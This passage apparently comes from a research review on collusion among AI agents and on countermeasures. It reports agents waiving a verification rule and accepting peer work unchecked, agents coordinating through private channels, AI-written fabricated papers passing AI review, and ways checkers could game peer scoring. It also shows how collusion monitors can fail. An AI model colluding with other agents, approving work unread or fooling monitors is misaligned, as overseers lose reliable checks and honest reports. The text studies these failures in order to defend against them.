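Replacing one agent did not stop the other from breaking the rule. Without the reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its experienced partner still accepted 56% to 99% of the newcomer's work without the log. With the reward, newcomers soon learned to accept work without the log too. Even when the newcomer was a different model, the habit returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

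The penalty was a weak test of punishment. If a wrong verdict earned nothing, a 10-point fine only cancelled the reward for accepting sound work, so the agent was no worse off than if it had rejected the work. A larger fine might have worked better.

The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once complete logs could get through, when Cahyono gave one agent faulty work, its partner accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. The agents had been waiving a rule they couldn't satisfy, which is a milder failing than approving work they knew to be wrong. It is still worrying that most of them kept waiving the rule after the incentive was gone.

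Agents may coordinate more easily if they can talk in private. *Colosseum* (2026) simulated hospitals, software teams and logistics, and found that giving two agents a secret channel changed both their actions and how collusive their messages looked, even though nobody had told them to collude. Cahyono summarizes the work as showing that private channels let agents form coalitions that gain at the team's expense.

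### How low effort can become normal

Authors and reviewers can also settle into bad habits without agreeing to. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* models a research community in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed mainly to get accepted, and reviewers choose between assessing work carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. Whichever choice currently brings more reward becomes more common.

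Suppose that researchers do better by designing papers for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and that reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than 60% of papers are designed this way, because such papers take little effort to produce and add to the workload. If both shares start below these thresholds, the community moves towards exploration and careful review. If both start above them, it moves towards low effort by both groups, and nobody gains by reforming alone. If only one share starts above its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting shares and on which group adapts faster. Temporary support for careful review can then have a lasting effect, but only if it is large enough to move the community across the boundary between the two outcomes.

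A simulation like this can show which quantities matter and that the trap is possible under stated assumptions, but not that any real community is in it, because the researchers chose the inputs for illustration. The two stable outcomes also require that superficial review makes low-effort work more profitable and that extra low-effort submissions make superficial review more attractive. If the second condition fails, for instance because the organiser hires more reviewers to handle the extra submissions, there is no trap.

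Experiments cited in the paper support part of the first link. In one, AI agents wrote fabricated papers without running any experiments, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. In another, auditors who saw only the manuscript identified problems with 54% accuracy, compared with 82% when they also saw records of how the work was done.

### Measures borrowed from human cartels

Governments have long dealt with firms that secretly agree to fix prices or rig bids. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the countermeasures into five groups and proposes versions for AI. The table pairs a human example from each group with the nearest experimental evidence on AI.

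| Measure | Human example | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines and bans from public contracts | Penalties stopped simple pricing programs from colluding, but a small one had little effect on Cahyono's agents |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Proposals only |
| Monitoring and auditing | Screening bids for suspicious patterns | Detectors may recognise instructions to collude rather than decisions to do so |
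| Market design | Sealed bids | Letting complete logs through ended the rule-breaking in Cahyono's task |
| Governance | Rotating officials between posts | Replacing one agent failed while the reward continued |

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a problem with programs that monitor a model's internal activity for collusion. The programs had seemed almost perfect, but tests with agents that were told to collude and refused showed that they mostly detected the instruction. A detector trained on the agents' own choices scored 0.73 without the instruction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An organiser who tests a detector only on agents that obey orders to collude may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

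It can also be hard to decide whom to sanction. Idowu and colleagues point out that coordination may emerge without any one agent being clearly responsible, and that a developer can slightly modify a punished agent and redeploy it under a new name. Overly broad penalties could discourage useful cooperation, such as two checkers comparing notes on a difficult step.

Rewards for reporting a partner are meant to destroy the trust that collusion depends on. MAN, a member of the European truck cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the scheme. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first AI agent to report collusion should escape punishment and that later reporters should receive smaller benefits. They also suggest adding agents whose only job is to expose the others.

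If two checkers each save 8 per item by approving everything unread, and there is always a 90% chance of another item, each can expect to save 80 in total. A reward for reporting the other therefore has to exceed 80. The partner's fine has to be at least as large as the reward, or the pair can stage some collusion, have one report the other, and share the profit. The organiser also needs evidence such as logs, or the reward will encourage false accusations.

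### Mixing different models

Using varied models mainly reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so changing the model helps more than rewording its instructions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

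More independence does not guarantee better verdicts. On one test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second test, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the frontier models. Variety is probably more useful for finding errors than for voting, because a weak checker that notices one unusual fault helps even if it is wrong about much else.

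Variety also partly protects against conformity. Shehata and Li found that endorsements from a model's own family reduced accuracy more than endorsements from a mixed group. Variety protects less against coordination. Cahyono's mixed pairs quickly returned to their old habit.

### Testing peer scoring on language models

Peer scoring doesn't need a judge who knows the truth, so a blind spot in the judge matters less. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested a version in which a small "expert" model predicts one participant's answer before and after reading another's. If reading the second answer raises the expert's probability for the first from 20% to 60%, the second answer's author scores the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. An answer that doesn't change the expert's prediction scores zero, so checkers who all write "no errors" without reading gain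 nothing. Under the theorem's assumptions, no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score than honesty does.

In the training experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. These answers came from four copies of a model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using verdicts from a judge about 50 times the expert's size.

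A second experiment tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scoring still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it improved with more participants. Peer scoring took roughly two to three times as much computation as an ordinary judge.

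These results are promising for scoring answers, but the participants did not have to decide whether to make an effort, and most of the copies in the training experiment were honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, not a group that colludes. For example, checkers could agree to call every long proof flawed and every short one sound. Their reports would vary from proof to proof and predict one another well, so an expert that learned the pattern would give high scores to checkers who had looked only at the length.
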